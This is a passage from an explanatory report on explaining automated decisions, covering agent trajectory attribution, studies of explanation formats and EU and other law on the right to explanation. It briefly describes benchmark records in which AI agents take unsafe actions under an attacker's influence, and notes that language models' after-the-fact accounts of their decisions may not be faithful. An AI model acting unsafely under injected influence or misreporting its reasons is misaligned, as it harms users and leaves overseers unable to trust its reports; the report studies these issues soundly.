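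Another of their experiments is closer to a faithfulness test. The models kept a profile of each opponent, with numbers for traits such as aggressiveness, and received it as input before each move. Wang and colleagues changed only one of these numbers at a time. The models' moves changed in about a quarter of cases, and nearly 90% of the effects went in the expected direction, so the stored beliefs did influence play. A shop could use the same design by making its agent fill in a field such as "fraud risk: high" before it decides, then editing the field and checking whether the decision changes.

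### Finding the step that mattered

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tries to identify which earlier step led an agent to do what it did. Agent frameworks store their records in different formats, so the method first converts every record into an ordered list of components. Each component has a *role* field for its source, such as the system, the user, the assistant or a tool, and a *content* field for the text. A tool call and its result form a single component.

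The schema has so few fields that it can accommodate almost any agent. But it has no separate fields for the time of a step, the model version or the permissions the agent had, all of which an investigator might want.

They converted 1,351 records from three sets of tests, in which agents completed tasks, took unsafe actions or refused unsafe requests. Each record has a label for one *primary cause*. Some unsafe actions also have labels for a *chain* of further steps that passed on an attacker's influence or helped carry out the action. In Omar's case, the fraud score could be the primary cause and the reviewer's answer a link in the chain.

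Chen and colleagues then test two simple ways of finding the primary cause. *Incremental attribution* reveals the components one by one and measures how much each raises the probability of the agent's action y:

log p(y | c₁, …, cᵢ) − log p(y | c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁)

*Leave-one-out attribution* starts with the complete record and removes one component at a time:

log p(y | all components) − log p(y | all components except cᵢ)

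(If the action consists of several pieces of text, they average this difference over the pieces.)

Suppose the probability of refusing Omar is 0.20 after his request alone, 0.30 after the policy page, 0.80 after the fraud score and 0.95 after the reviewer's answer. From the complete record, removing the policy page lowers it to 0.85, removing the score to 0.90, and removing the reviewer's answer to 0.80. With natural logarithms, the results are:

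| Component | Incremental | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Policy page | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Fraud score | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Reviewer's answer | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The first method ranks the fraud score highest and the second ranks it lowest. Leave-one-out deletes the score from the record but keeps the reviewer's "refuse", which the score may have caused. The incremental method has the opposite weakness of favouring whichever of two similar pieces of evidence came first.

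Neither method did well in the benchmark. The table gives the share of records in which each ranked the labelled cause first:

| Behaviour | Incremental | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the task | 62% | 37% |
| Unsafe action | 34% | 54% |
| Refusing an unsafe request | 15% | 70% |
| All | 37% | 54% |

Task-completing actions are easier to attribute only with the incremental method, although Chen and colleagues write that they are consistently easier. The distance between the cause and the action made a bigger difference. Leave-one-out found the labelled cause of a refusal 95% of the time when it came immediately before the refusal, but only 45% of the time when other steps came in between.

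The labels are uncertain. Language models helped to produce them, and although Chen and colleagues mention human review, the validation procedure they describe consists of automatic checks and another language model. They acknowledge that some records have more than one plausible attribution. In Omar's record, for example, a reasonable person could blame either the fraud score or the reviewer.

The shop can get a clearer answer by rerunning the case from the point where the score arrived. It changes the score from 0.82 to 0.10 and lets the reviewer and the agent continue. If the agent approves the refund in 17 of 20 such runs but refuses it in 19 of 20 runs with the original score, the score made the difference, however it influenced the decision. The shop needs repeated runs because the agent may decide differently each time. It also needs a test copy of the system so that the reruns don't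 pay out real refunds.

### A shared vocabulary for records

Developers with thousands of agent records can't read them all. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) offers a standard set of labels called Act·ONOMY, built from 565 descriptions of agent behaviour in 20 research papers. It has 10 main actions, such as planning, retrieval, evaluating and executing, which divide into 46 subactions and 120 narrower categories.

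Two of the researchers independently labelled 20 new sentences. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.87 for main actions and 0.72 for subactions. A language model's agreement with one of them was 0.74 for main actions and 0.71 for subactions. That is respectable, but 20 sentences is a small sample for 46 subactions.

Gao and colleagues used the labels to compare agents, with 100 records for each. For SWE-Agent, which fixes software bugs, 29.5% of the labelled behaviour was executing and 15.7% was reasoning. For HyperAgent, which does similar work, 17.3% was executing and 24.0% was reasoning. They suggest that different workflows and different bugs may explain the difference.

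Labels like these make records searchable. A shop could find every run in which its agent retrieved a policy but never checked whether its decision complied with it. The labels don't explain why Omar was refused, because a run that ended in approval could have had the same labels up to the last step. The software also takes some labels from what the agent wrote about its own thinking, so the doubts about reasoning text apply to those labels too.

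### What Omar could learn

Each kind of explanation would give the shop something different about the same refusal:

| Explanation | What it would report | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Account requested afterwards | The 30-day limit | The rule for faulty goods, the fraud score and the reviewer |
| Reasoning text | Both time limits and the reviewer's advice | The fraud score |
| Record | The policy, the score and the advice, in order | Which of them made the difference |
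| Feature weights for the last step | The influence of each part of the agent's input | That the reviewer's advice may have come from the score |
| Check for faults | That the reply contradicts the policy on faulty goods | Whether the refusal depended on that mistake |
| Trajectory attribution | The score or the reviewer as the main cause, depending on the method | Whether the score was right |
| Rerun with a low score | That the agent would usually have approved the refund | Why the tool returned 0.82 |

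None of them explains the fraud score of 0.82. The fraud tool is a scoring model like the one Ana's lender uses, so it needs its own explanation, such as a list of principal reasons. The agent received only one word from the reviewer, so the reviewer's reasoning is also missing unless its operator kept it. If the rerun gave the result above, an honest answer to Omar would be that his request was within the 60 days for faulty goods and that the shop refused it because of a high fraud score. He could then ask what the score was based on and whether the tool had confused him with somebody else.

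## Which formats help the people who receive them?

An honest answer would help Omar look for a mistake in his fraud score, but it might not make him feel that the shop had treated him fairly. Researchers who test explanations on people measure several outcomes, and "explanations help" can refer to any of them. If they studied Ana's lender, they might look at:

- *Understanding*: whether Ana can tell why the lender refused her.
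- *Sense of fairness*: whether she thinks it decided in a fair way.
- *Ability to contest*: whether she can spot a wrong record or an unlawful reason and argue against it.
- *Ability to act*: whether she can work out how to get a loan next time.
- *Appropriate reliance*: whether a loan officer who receives the formula's output as advice follows it when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong.

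Helping people feel fairly treated can conflict with helping them challenge mistakes. If the lender had recorded Ana's debt wrongly, a letter that left her feeling fairly treated would make her less likely to challenge the refusal.

### Four styles and the sense of fairness

In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) tested whether the style of an explanation affects how just people find a decision. They wrote fictional cases in five settings: a personal loan, a promotion at work, car insurance priced using a device that records driving, an overbooked flight, and a bank account frozen on suspicion of money laundering. Every decision went against the person, as when an insurer denied a driver called Sarah its cheapest premium.

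They compared four styles:

- *Input influence* gives a factor weight for each feature.
- *Sensitivity* gives a counterfactual for each feature.
- *Case-based* describes the most similar past case. Sarah reads about Claire, an earlier customer with much the same driving habits, who had an accident the following year.
- *Demographic* gives statistics on the outcomes of people of the same age, sex, income or occupation.

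Participants rated their agreement with five statements, including that they understood the process, that it was fair, and that the person deserved the outcome. Nineteen people did this in a laboratory while thinking aloud. Another 325 took part online in five groups of 65. Each group saw 12 cases, either all with the same style of explanation or all with none. In a second online experiment, 65 people saw four lenders or insurers turn down the same person, each giving a different style of explanation.

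People who saw only one style gave similar ratings regardless of which style they saw. The styles differed significantly only in how fair people found the loan process (p = 0.046) and how appropriate they found the factors (p = 0.001). With four settings and five statements, chance could easily produce a result like the one for loan fairness. The tests also appear to compare the styles only with each other, so they don't show whether any explanation seemed fairer than no explanation.

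The differences between explanation styles were clearer when people could compare them. Style affected how people rated the process and factors for both loans and insurance, and for loans it also affected whether they thought the applicant deserved the outcome. Case-based explanations were rated worst, most consistently when compared with sensitivity-based ones.

Participants' comments in the laboratory suggest why. One participant objected that an employee might do well even though a similar colleague had done badly. The same participant approved of a loan refusal because the explanation offered alternatives, such as asking for a smaller loan. Another participant could not use the information that 1.5% of women had had their accounts frozen.

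People's dislike of case-based explanations isn't necessarily a reason to avoid them. The insurer judges Sarah by what other drivers did whichever style of explanation it uses, and Claire's case may only have made this more obvious. Binns and colleagues warn that a style could exploit people's biases to make decisions seem more just than they are.

Someone who understands a decision also does not necessarily accept it. Ratings of fairness had a correlation of only 0.40 with ratings of understanding, compared with 0.69 with ratings of deservedness.

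The contrast between the two online experiments matters to anyone choosing a format for a standard letter. A regulator or design team will probably compare the formats side by side and notice differences that Ana, who receives only one letter, would not. She might notice them if she applied to several lenders.

### Four explanations before legal experts

In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues asked legal experts to judge explanations against the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They contacted about thirty experts, nine of whom completed a questionnaire, and held six interviews of about half an hour each. The experts played the in-house legal adviser of a bank whose model, a large set of decision trees, had refused a customer credit.

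State and colleagues used four kinds of explanation. *Global SHAP* plotted how much each feature matters to the model on average, and *local SHAP* plotted the weights for the individual customer. *DiCE* showed two counterfactuals in a table. *LORE* gave a pair of rules, one for the refusal and one for a different outcome. For Ana, the pair might be "refused if income is 2,000 or less and debt is 12,000 or more" and "approved if income is 3,300 or more and debt is 12,000 or less", with her years at the address unchanged.

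Every expert rated global SHAP and two of the other three:

| Explanation | Experts | Own understanding | Clear to an average customer? | Enough to contest the decision? | Enough to check that it is lawful and fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP | 9 | None for some, partial for others | No | No | No |
| Local SHAP | 8 | Mostly helped, with questions left | Evenly split | Evenly split | No |
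| DiCE | 6 | Helped, with questions left | Mostly no | Yes, by a small majority | No |
| LORE | 4 | From "not at all" to "very well" | Evenly split | As many "no" as undecided | Opinions varied |

The counterfactuals were more useful for contesting a decision than for checking that it was lawful. One expert thought they would please customers by showing them how to improve their creditworthiness, but found them no help in assessing discrimination. Another valued them for checking that the bank had entered the data correctly. There was also doubt about whether a counterfactual that the customer can't act on is an explanation at all.

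According to one comment on local SHAP, customers could contest a decision without understanding the explanation, because they would know where to inquire further.

The interviewed experts disagreed about presentation. Most wanted text combined with plots, but some leaned towards narrative and others towards visuals. One argued for layers, with a short explanation first and more detail for anyone who clicks. Questionnaire answers had favoured explanations of the single decision over global ones, but two interviewees wanted both.

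The interviewees also disagreed about the audience for explanations. One suggested separate benchmarks for the average person and the average lawyer, while another doubted that an average user exists. Two wanted a justification showing that the decision was lawful, which none of the four formats provides.

The study is more useful for the objections it collected than for ranking the formats. LORE received four ratings, so one expert changing their mind could turn an even split into a majority. Each method also had its own layout, so a low rating for SHAP may partly reflect its plots. The column on average customers contains lawyers' guesses about them.

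### Accuracy, trust and reliance

Larger experiments have mostly studied people who receive advice from an AI system rather than people it has refused. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 such studies from 27 articles. Participants chose between two possible answers, and effects on the share they got right were measured in standard deviations. If the standard deviation of people's accuracy is 10 percentage points, for example, an effect of 0.5 is a gain of 5 points.

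| Comparison | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice with an explanation, against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI advice with an explanation, against AI advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

The explanation therefore adds less than one percentage point in this example, and even that may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from poorly documented random assignment. In the comparison with AI advice alone, the effect was 0.28 in high-risk studies and 0.05 in low-risk studies, where it was not distinguishable from zero (p = 0.38).

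Haag also compared factor weights, counterfactuals and examples, and found no significant difference between them. This doesn't prove they are equally good. If explanations add almost nothing on average, there is little for the format to change. The tasks also varied, and a format that helps with one task may hinder another. Haag discusses a theory that performance depends on how well the presentation fits the task, but his comparison of types doesn't test it.

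Accuracy is also an incomplete measure of reliance. Suppose a program advises a loan officer on 100 applications and is right about 80 of them. The officer might decide as follows:

| | Advice alone | Advice with a persuasive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed, out of 80 | 70 | 78 |
| Wrong advice overridden, out of 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 80 | 80 |

With the explanation, accuracy stays the same, but the officer catches only 2 of the program's 20 mistakes instead of 10. A bank that employs the officer as a safeguard would want to know this, and the overall share of correct decisions doesn't show it.

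Trust is no better as a substitute. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between a system's explainability and users' trust in it. But in the example above, the officer's increased trust is the problem. The trade-press article *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (iStart) describes research on screening innovation proposals in which narrative explanations could discourage people from overriding flawed advice. The article is a reason to measure overrides separately, but it is not strong evidence of how often this happens.

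Some individual experiments find differences between formats. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) summarises two studies in which non-experts classified either rows of data or short texts. Showing similar examples was the only condition that improved overall performance in either study. When important features were highlighted, performance was lower than in the control condition for rows of data and higher for texts.

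Example-based explanations did best in those studies and worst in the one by Binns and colleagues. The results are compatible because the recipients used the explanations for different purposes. A loan officer can use two similar past applicants to judge a borderline case, whereas an applicant may resent the comparison. A bank that tested a format only on its staff could easily choose the wrong one for its customers.

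### Tailoring the explanation

If recipients need different things, the obvious response is to adapt the explanation to them. *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support* (Nunes and Jannach, 2020) found that developers seldom did so. It covered 217 studies of programs that give advice, from medical expert systems to film recommenders. Of the 190 that presented a technique or tool for generating explanations, only 16 (8%) tailored them to the context or to the user's expertise. The search dates from August 2016, before the papers on SHAP, counterfactuals and anchors, so the share may be higher now.

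Tailoring explanations to the user can also make them less useful for decisions. In one experiment, personalised tag clouds made a recommender seem more transparent and slightly increased satisfaction, but were worse than non-personalised ones at helping people decide well and quickly. In another series of experiments, explanations that stressed the features each user cared about raised satisfaction, but in one case they made people significantly worse at judging whether the product would suit them. Leaving out what the user hadn't thought to ask about probably makes such explanations both more pleasant to read and less informative.

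Even without personalisation, a format can have mixed effects. In one study in the review, lists of pros and cons increased trust and satisfaction but slowed people down. The extra time may be worthwhile when choosing a mortgage, but not when choosing a film. Nunes and Jannach found that most researchers never stated the purpose of their explanations, which makes such trade-offs hard to judge.

There is more reason to tailor explanations to a person's expertise and task than to personality. One study in the review found that experts and novices prefer different explanations. CG3HCI's *New UMUAI Paper* (2025), a research group's summary of its own experiment, reports that personality traits may matter less than expected in complex decisions. It also suggests that combining styles may work better than relying on one.

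A lender can partly tailor an explanation to its recipient without profiling anyone. It knows whether it is writing to an applicant, a loan officer or an auditor, and it can let the recipient choose the question. Winikoff recommended a similar approach for agents after finding that shorter answers raised trust but did not clearly improve people's sense of understanding.

### One format for every recipient?

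None of these studies identifies a format that works best for everyone, and Binns and colleagues conclude that there may be no best approach. The evidence against a single format is still fairly weak, because it comes from differences between experiments that used different tasks and measures. Hardly any of it compares applicants, officers and auditors who received explanations of the same decision.

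The decisions were also mostly hypothetical. The people who rated Sarah's treatment would not pay her premium, and they couldn't appeal or ask for a human review. The legal experts were advising an imaginary bank. Neither study could show whether an explanation led anyone to correct a record, win an appeal or get a loan later, so whether explanations help people contest decisions or act on them remains a matter of opinion.

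Replacing human participants with language models would make larger studies cheap. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* tests this idea, but on the short texts the models did so well without advice that no explanation could help much. Those results therefore can't show how people who need advice would rely on it.

A lender could run a better test with the letters it already sends. It could randomly give refused applicants either the principal reasons alone or the same reasons with two counterfactuals, then count corrected records, successful appeals and later approvals. If 2% of applicants who received the first letter found an error, and 3% of those who received the second, the lender would need about 3,800 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large lender may refuse that many people in an ordinary month.

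## What does the law require an explanation to say?

A lender must still send letters while it runs such a test, and the law determines part of what they contain. American lenders must give the principal reasons for a refusal. In the European Union, lawyers disagreed for years about whether people like Ana had a right to any explanation of their own case.

### The dispute over the GDPR

The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, lets people request "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions (Article 15). These are decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to such a decision unless a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or they explicitly consent. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must let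 the person ask for a human to step in, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Neither article mentions an explanation. Recital 71 does, alongside the other safeguards, but recitals belong to a regulation's preamble and aren't binding.

In 2016, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would effectively create a "right to explanation". A year later, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, in *Why a right to explanation of automated decision-making does not exist*, argued that it would not. (Wachter and Mittelstadt also helped to propose counterfactual explanations that year.)

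They distinguish an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of a specific decision. They then look for a legal basis for the second kind and reject three candidates:

- Article 22 lists human intervention, a point of view and a way to contest the decision, but no explanation. An earlier draft of the GDPR did include one, so they think the legislators left it out on purpose.
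- Articles 13 and 14 require companies to notify people about automated decisions. A notice that comes before the decision can only describe the system.
- Article 15 applies after a decision too, but they read it in the light of how countries had applied the older Data Protection Directive of 1995, and conclude that it covers only how the system works.

This leaves a limited "right to be informed". Their reading of Article 22 is hard to fault. Their argument about Article 15 is weaker, because "the logic involved" could just as well mean the logic of one decision. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that the information must be meaningful to the person who receives it and at least enable her to exercise her rights. Ana would find it hard to contest a refusal without knowing what it was based on.

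The dispute matters little if a lender publishes a formula as simple as the one used to score Ana, but a general description of a neural network may leave an applicant with no idea why the lender refused her.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The case that settled most of this began when a mobile phone operator refused to enter into or extend a 10-euro-a-month contract with an Austrian woman, known in the proceedings as CK. An automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough.

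CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from saying more. It had already told her a score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court held that this wasn't enough for her to understand how the score came about.

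CK had won, but she still got no further information. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that Dun & Bradstreet had already done enough. She went to court again, and the judges appointed an expert to work out what the company had to tell her. The expert's list of minimum disclosures included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. To let her check this, the company would also have to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

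There were also clear signs that the explanation was false. The information CK received described her credit standing as very good, but the phone operator had relied on a profile that rated her too unreliable to pay 10 euros a month. This is what Jacovi and Goldberg mean by a plausible but unfaithful explanation. CK could notice the discrepancy only because the operator had turned her down.

The Viennese judges asked the EU's highest court what "meaningful information" has to include, but they had to wait for a pending case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. The question in that case was whether a bureau makes an automated decision when someone else uses its score. According to a summary by the Eerste Kamer (2025), the upper house of the Dutch parliament, the court held in December 2023 that the bureau does if the final decision depends mainly on the score, even if a human makes that final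 decision. Without that ruling, a lender could have avoided Article 22 by having an employee sign off on every score.

### The "procedure and principles actually applied"

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of both how the decision-making mechanism works and the result it produced in their case. The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach a result such as a credit profile.

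The Court reached this conclusion in three steps. It first compared the language versions of Article 15, in which the information has to be "useful" (Dutch), "relevant" (Romanian) or "significant" (Spanish), and decided that all these meanings apply together. It then considered Article 12, which requires companies to be concise, transparent and intelligible. Finally, it considered why people need the information. Their right to contest automated decisions would not fully protect them if they couldn't first understand the reasons for those decisions.

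This last step is close to what Selbst and Powles had argued. Wachter and colleagues turned out to be wrong about Article 15, but not about everything. The Court did not treat Recital 71 as binding by itself. It used the recital to interpret Article 15, as recitals are meant to be used. The right also has the limits they described, since it attaches to decisions covered by Article 22. (Article 15 requires the information "at least in those cases", which leaves some room for a wider duty.)

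The person has to be able to understand which of her data the company used. The company can't describe every step of the process in detail or just send a complex mathematical formula, because neither is concise and intelligible. It also can't avoid this by claiming that its model is too complicated to explain.

"Actually applied" may be the most important phrase in the judgment. It effectively requires faithfulness, although the Court doesn't use the term. If Ana's lender told her that it weighted her income, debt and years at address equally, the statement would be concise and easy to understand, but it would fail this requirement because it is false. An explanation based on a simpler imitation of the model looks doubtful for the same reason, at least where the two give different results for the person concerned. This is an inference, since the Court did not discuss such methods.

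### Varying the data

The judgment is more specific about profiling like CK's. The Viennese court could find it sufficient for her to be told to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This looks much like a counterfactual explanation, and it is the closest the Court of Justice of the European Union comes to approving a format.

The Court approves such an explanation only cautiously, as one the national court "could" accept. The Court's sentence can also be read in two ways. It may describe a counterfactual about the decision, such as that Ana would have got the loan with an income of 3,300 euros, or a statement about the score, such as that every extra 1,000 euros of income adds 50 points. Dun & Bradstreet produced only a score, and a bureau may not know its client's pass mark. Without it, the bureau could tell an applicant what would have raised her score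 to 350, but not whether 350 was enough.

A counterfactual alone might also fall short of the requirement that people can tell which data the company used. "With an income of 3,300 euros, we would have approved you" doesn't reveal that the lender scores debt or length of residence. Ana's lender could solve this with a few more sentences:

> Our computer refused your application. It used your monthly income (2,000 euros), your debt (12,000 euros) and your time at your current address (one year). Income and time at an address add points, and debt takes points off. You scored 285 and needed 350. We would have approved you with an income of 3,300 euros, or with a debt of 5,500 euros, if everything else had stayed the same.

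That would probably satisfy the Court, and it would be more useful to Ana than either the formula or a ticked box marked "length of residence". A lender with a neural network could also write most of it, since the lender can find and check counterfactuals by running the model. The sentence about which features add points would be difficult to write, because in a neural network whether a feature adds points may depend on the applicant.

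### Trade secrets and who gets to check

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law supported this argument, because it generally gave people no right of access if the information would compromise a company's secrets. The Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow a general rule like this. A country can't decide in advance how to balance the right of access against the protection of trade secrets, and weighing the two can't result in a refusal to provide any information.

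A company that wants to protect a secret must instead give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person gets to see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the year of scores on the expert's list. The company, which has the most to hide, therefore doesn't make the decision, but CK would still have to bring a case before anyone examined the information.

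Dutch judges had taken a similar position two years earlier. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely granted requests by drivers for the ride companies Uber and Ola who wanted to know how the companies' algorithms worked, according to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on the rulings. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court did not accept trade secrets as a reason to withhold information relevant to explaining algorithmic decisions. The court also dismissed Uber's human reviews as symbolic.

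The Viennese judges had asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether CK must receive enough information to tell if the decision was based on what the company told her. The Court answered that she can check her own data under another part of Article 15, and that Dun & Bradstreet must explain why the actual profile differed from the score it gave her. It did not say that an explanation must let its recipient verify the calculation. Ana could verify hers in a minute if she had the formula, but with a secret model she depends on an authority or a judge to find out whether the explanation describes what was "actually applied".

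### The Dutch draft guidance

The judgment leaves companies to work out what a good explanation looks like. In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published draft guidance on this and invited comments until 26 May. The draft divides explanations into general and specific ones, according to *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

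A *general* explanation describes the decision process for everyone. It covers all the categories of data that the company may use and how much the factors weigh overall, and people should get it without asking, usually before the decision. A *specific* explanation is about one person's decision and comes on request, in principle within a month. It includes:

- the personal data that served as factors;
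- the essential elements of the algorithm, such as the weight of each factor in this decision and any intermediate scores;
- how the data relates to the outcome.

The authority recommends presenting the material in layers. In the first, the person learns that a computer made the decision, what the decision means for her, which data mattered most and what her rights are. She can click through to a second layer for the detailed explanation. A legal expert in *The explanation dialogues* had suggested much the same.

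The draft also follows an Amsterdam court in advising against the words "may", "could" and "possibly". PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) quotes its example of a bad explanation, which tells an applicant that she scored high on "FEAT_1_V.0.1". The improved version says that the company rejected her application and that the amount she wanted to borrow had the greatest impact. This is better, but it still gives only a principal reason, from which she could guess that she should have asked for less but not how much less.

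Giving weights also requires choosing a reference point, which the letter above avoids. As Hogan Lovells and PPC Land describe it, the draft would require weights without specifying the reference point.

### From readable to opaque models

The authority places models on a scale of readability, with small sets of rules, small decision trees and simple regressions at the readable end. Its example is a formula that prices a house in Groningen at 100,000 euros plus 5,000 for every square metre. Such models have three helpful properties: equal changes in the input have equal effects, the effects always go in the same direction, and few factors interact. Ana's formula has all three.

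Larger sets of rules, larger trees and regressions with many variables come next, and a company has to do some work to make them transparent. The draft names two techniques for this, factor weights (with SHAP and LIME as tools) and comparative explanations (counterfactuals). The same techniques can sometimes help with neural networks.

The authority is sceptical of both. PPC Land reports that it cites an interdisciplinary study in which no available technique explained a decision completely enough for an individual to "control" it, which probably means to check it. Companies may have to add their own information. For models at the opaque end of the scale, where many factors interact and effects change direction, the authority sees no technique that yet explains enough. Before using such a model, a company must find out whether it can meet its duty to explain.

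Taken literally, this could rule out many neural networks for fully automated decisions. It also seems stricter than the judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, which said that for a credit profile it could be enough to tell people how different data would have changed the result. Such a statement can be exactly true even of an opaque model. The authority's doubts are justified if an explanation has to be complete, but the Court asked for one that lets people understand and contest the decision.

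A man in Finland asked why a lender had automatically refused him, and learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. He couldn't act on either counterfactual, but they were enough to start a wider debate about discrimination by algorithms.

### When the explainer is a language model

The authority does not accept a language model's account of itself as an explanation under the GDPR. It reasons that the model can't evaluate its own parameters or training. For example, a model asked for the square root of 9 gives 3, and when asked why, gives the reason that 3 times 3 is 9. This justifies the answer but doesn't describe how the model got it.

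The conclusion fits the evidence on self-explanations, although the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers deserves slightly more trust than the conclusion implies. An account that the model writes afterwards can't meet the "actually applied" standard without supporting evidence, so Omar's shop would need more than the agent's reply to him.

The GDPR gives Omar this right only if being refused a refund for headphones affects him significantly enough. CK's case suggests the threshold isn't very high, since she was refused a contract worth 10 euros a month, but the Court wasn't asked about that point.

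The guidance is not final. The authority said in a programme note for a May workshop, CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, that it would publish the text later in 2026, and no final version appears to have come out since. The text may change in response to the comments, so companies should treat the scale as a sign of the authority's views, not as law.

### What Uber's drivers were not told

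The same authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros in August 2026 over the automatic deactivation of drivers' accounts. It found that the automated deactivation was unlawful and that Uber had not sufficiently informed drivers about automated decision-making, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates Europe's data protection authorities. Uber has appealed, and there is no final judgment.

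The finding on information concerns Article 13, which requires a company to tell people in advance that it makes such decisions. It doesn't establish what Uber should have written to a driver whose account it had just blocked. The published summary also doesn't divide the fine between the two violations, so the full 825 million euros can't be attributed to a bad explanation.

### What other laws ask for

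The EU's AI Act has its own right to an explanation. Article 86 applies when a company or public body bases a decision about a person on the output of a high-risk AI system, and she considers that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The list of high-risk systems includes credit scoring but excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so Omar could probably not use this right to question his fraud score. Ana could use it if her lender's formula is sophisticated enough to count as AI.

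The date from which she could use this right is less certain. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in July moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026 and is in a different chapter from most of those duties, so the postponement may not cover it directly. But the right depends on which systems count as high-risk, so it will probably have little effect until the rules for classifying them apply.

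Outside Europe, Quebec's private-sector privacy act has required reasons for automated decisions since September 2023. California's privacy regulations give consumers a right to access information about automated decisions from January 2027. Australia instead requires companies to describe their automated decisions in their privacy policies.

| Law | Trigger | Recipient | Timing | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
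| GDPR, Article 15 | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | The person affected | On request | Procedure and principles actually applied, and which data the company used |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decision based on a listed high-risk system, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful | The person affected | On request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
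| Quebec, section 12.1 | Decision based exclusively on automated processing of personal information | The person affected | Notice of automation no later than the decision, the rest on request | Information used, reasons, principal factors and parameters, right to correct the information |
| California, access right | Significant decision, such as on a loan or a job, by technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement | The consumer | On request, from 1 January 2027 | Purpose, logic and outcome for this consumer |
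| Australia, privacy principle 1 | Computer program makes a decision, or does something substantially and directly related to it, that could significantly affect someone | Anyone who reads the privacy policy | In advance, from 10 December 2026 | Kinds of personal information used and kinds of decisions |

California's privacy law largely exempts data covered by federal rules for financial institutions, so a borrower refused credit there will usually still depend on the credit notice. The access right is likely to matter more to job applicants and tenants.

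### One letter for several laws

The four laws that provide for individual explanations overlap a good deal. Each requires some account of how the system contributed to the outcome, and none prescribes a technique such as SHAP or a particular reference point. Laws can also express the same duty in different words. A comment on draft Dutch credit rules, published by Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's gazette, notes that the draft uses "clear and comprehensible explanation" where the GDPR has "useful information", but that the rights are materially the same.

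The letter to Ana already states her data, the direction in which each feature counts, her score and the pass mark. If the lender added the principal factors, the purpose of the scoring and her right to correct mistakes, this one letter would cover most of what the GDPR, the AI Act, Quebec and California require in a simple case. Each addition makes the letter longer, and the GDPR requires it to be concise, but the lender can address this by presenting the information in layers.

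The lender needs a document separate from Ana's letter to meet the Australian requirement. A privacy policy exists before Ana applies and is the same for every applicant, so it can't include her score or the reasons for her refusal. The lender could combine the policy with the Dutch general explanation, since both describe the process in advance. But it could not publish Ana's letter as its privacy policy, or send her the policy as an explanation of her refusal.

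The laws also differ when a person takes part in the decision. Suppose a loan officer in each place sees Ana's score of 285, reads her file, and refuses her partly because of the score and partly because she gave two different dates for her last job. In Quebec, the decision is no longer based exclusively on automated processing, so section 12.1 doesn't require reasons. Under the GDPR, the lender has to explain how it calculated the score only if the score was the main reason for the refusal. Under Article 86, the lender would have to explain what part the score played whether or not it was the main reason, and also mention the two dates, because they were a main element of the decision. A program that generates explanations from the formula alone could not write this explanation, because the dates are only in the officer's notes.

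Most of these rights also depend on somebody asking. PPC Land reports that in a survey of 1,480 Dutch residents, which the authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five did not know they could ask for a human to intervene in an automated decision. Someone who doesn't know that is unlikely to request an explanation. American credit applicants are better off in this respect, because the lender must either send them the reasons or tell them they can ask.

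## What do existing standards fix, and why is there no single format?

A lender that knows what the law requires of its letter still has to choose a method, a reference point and the wording. Most technical standards define terms, list methods, grade systems by how open they are, or set out the fields of a public record, so they don't settle these choices. An EU law on online platforms comes closest to setting a fixed form for explaining individual decisions on a large scale.

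### Vocabulary and methods

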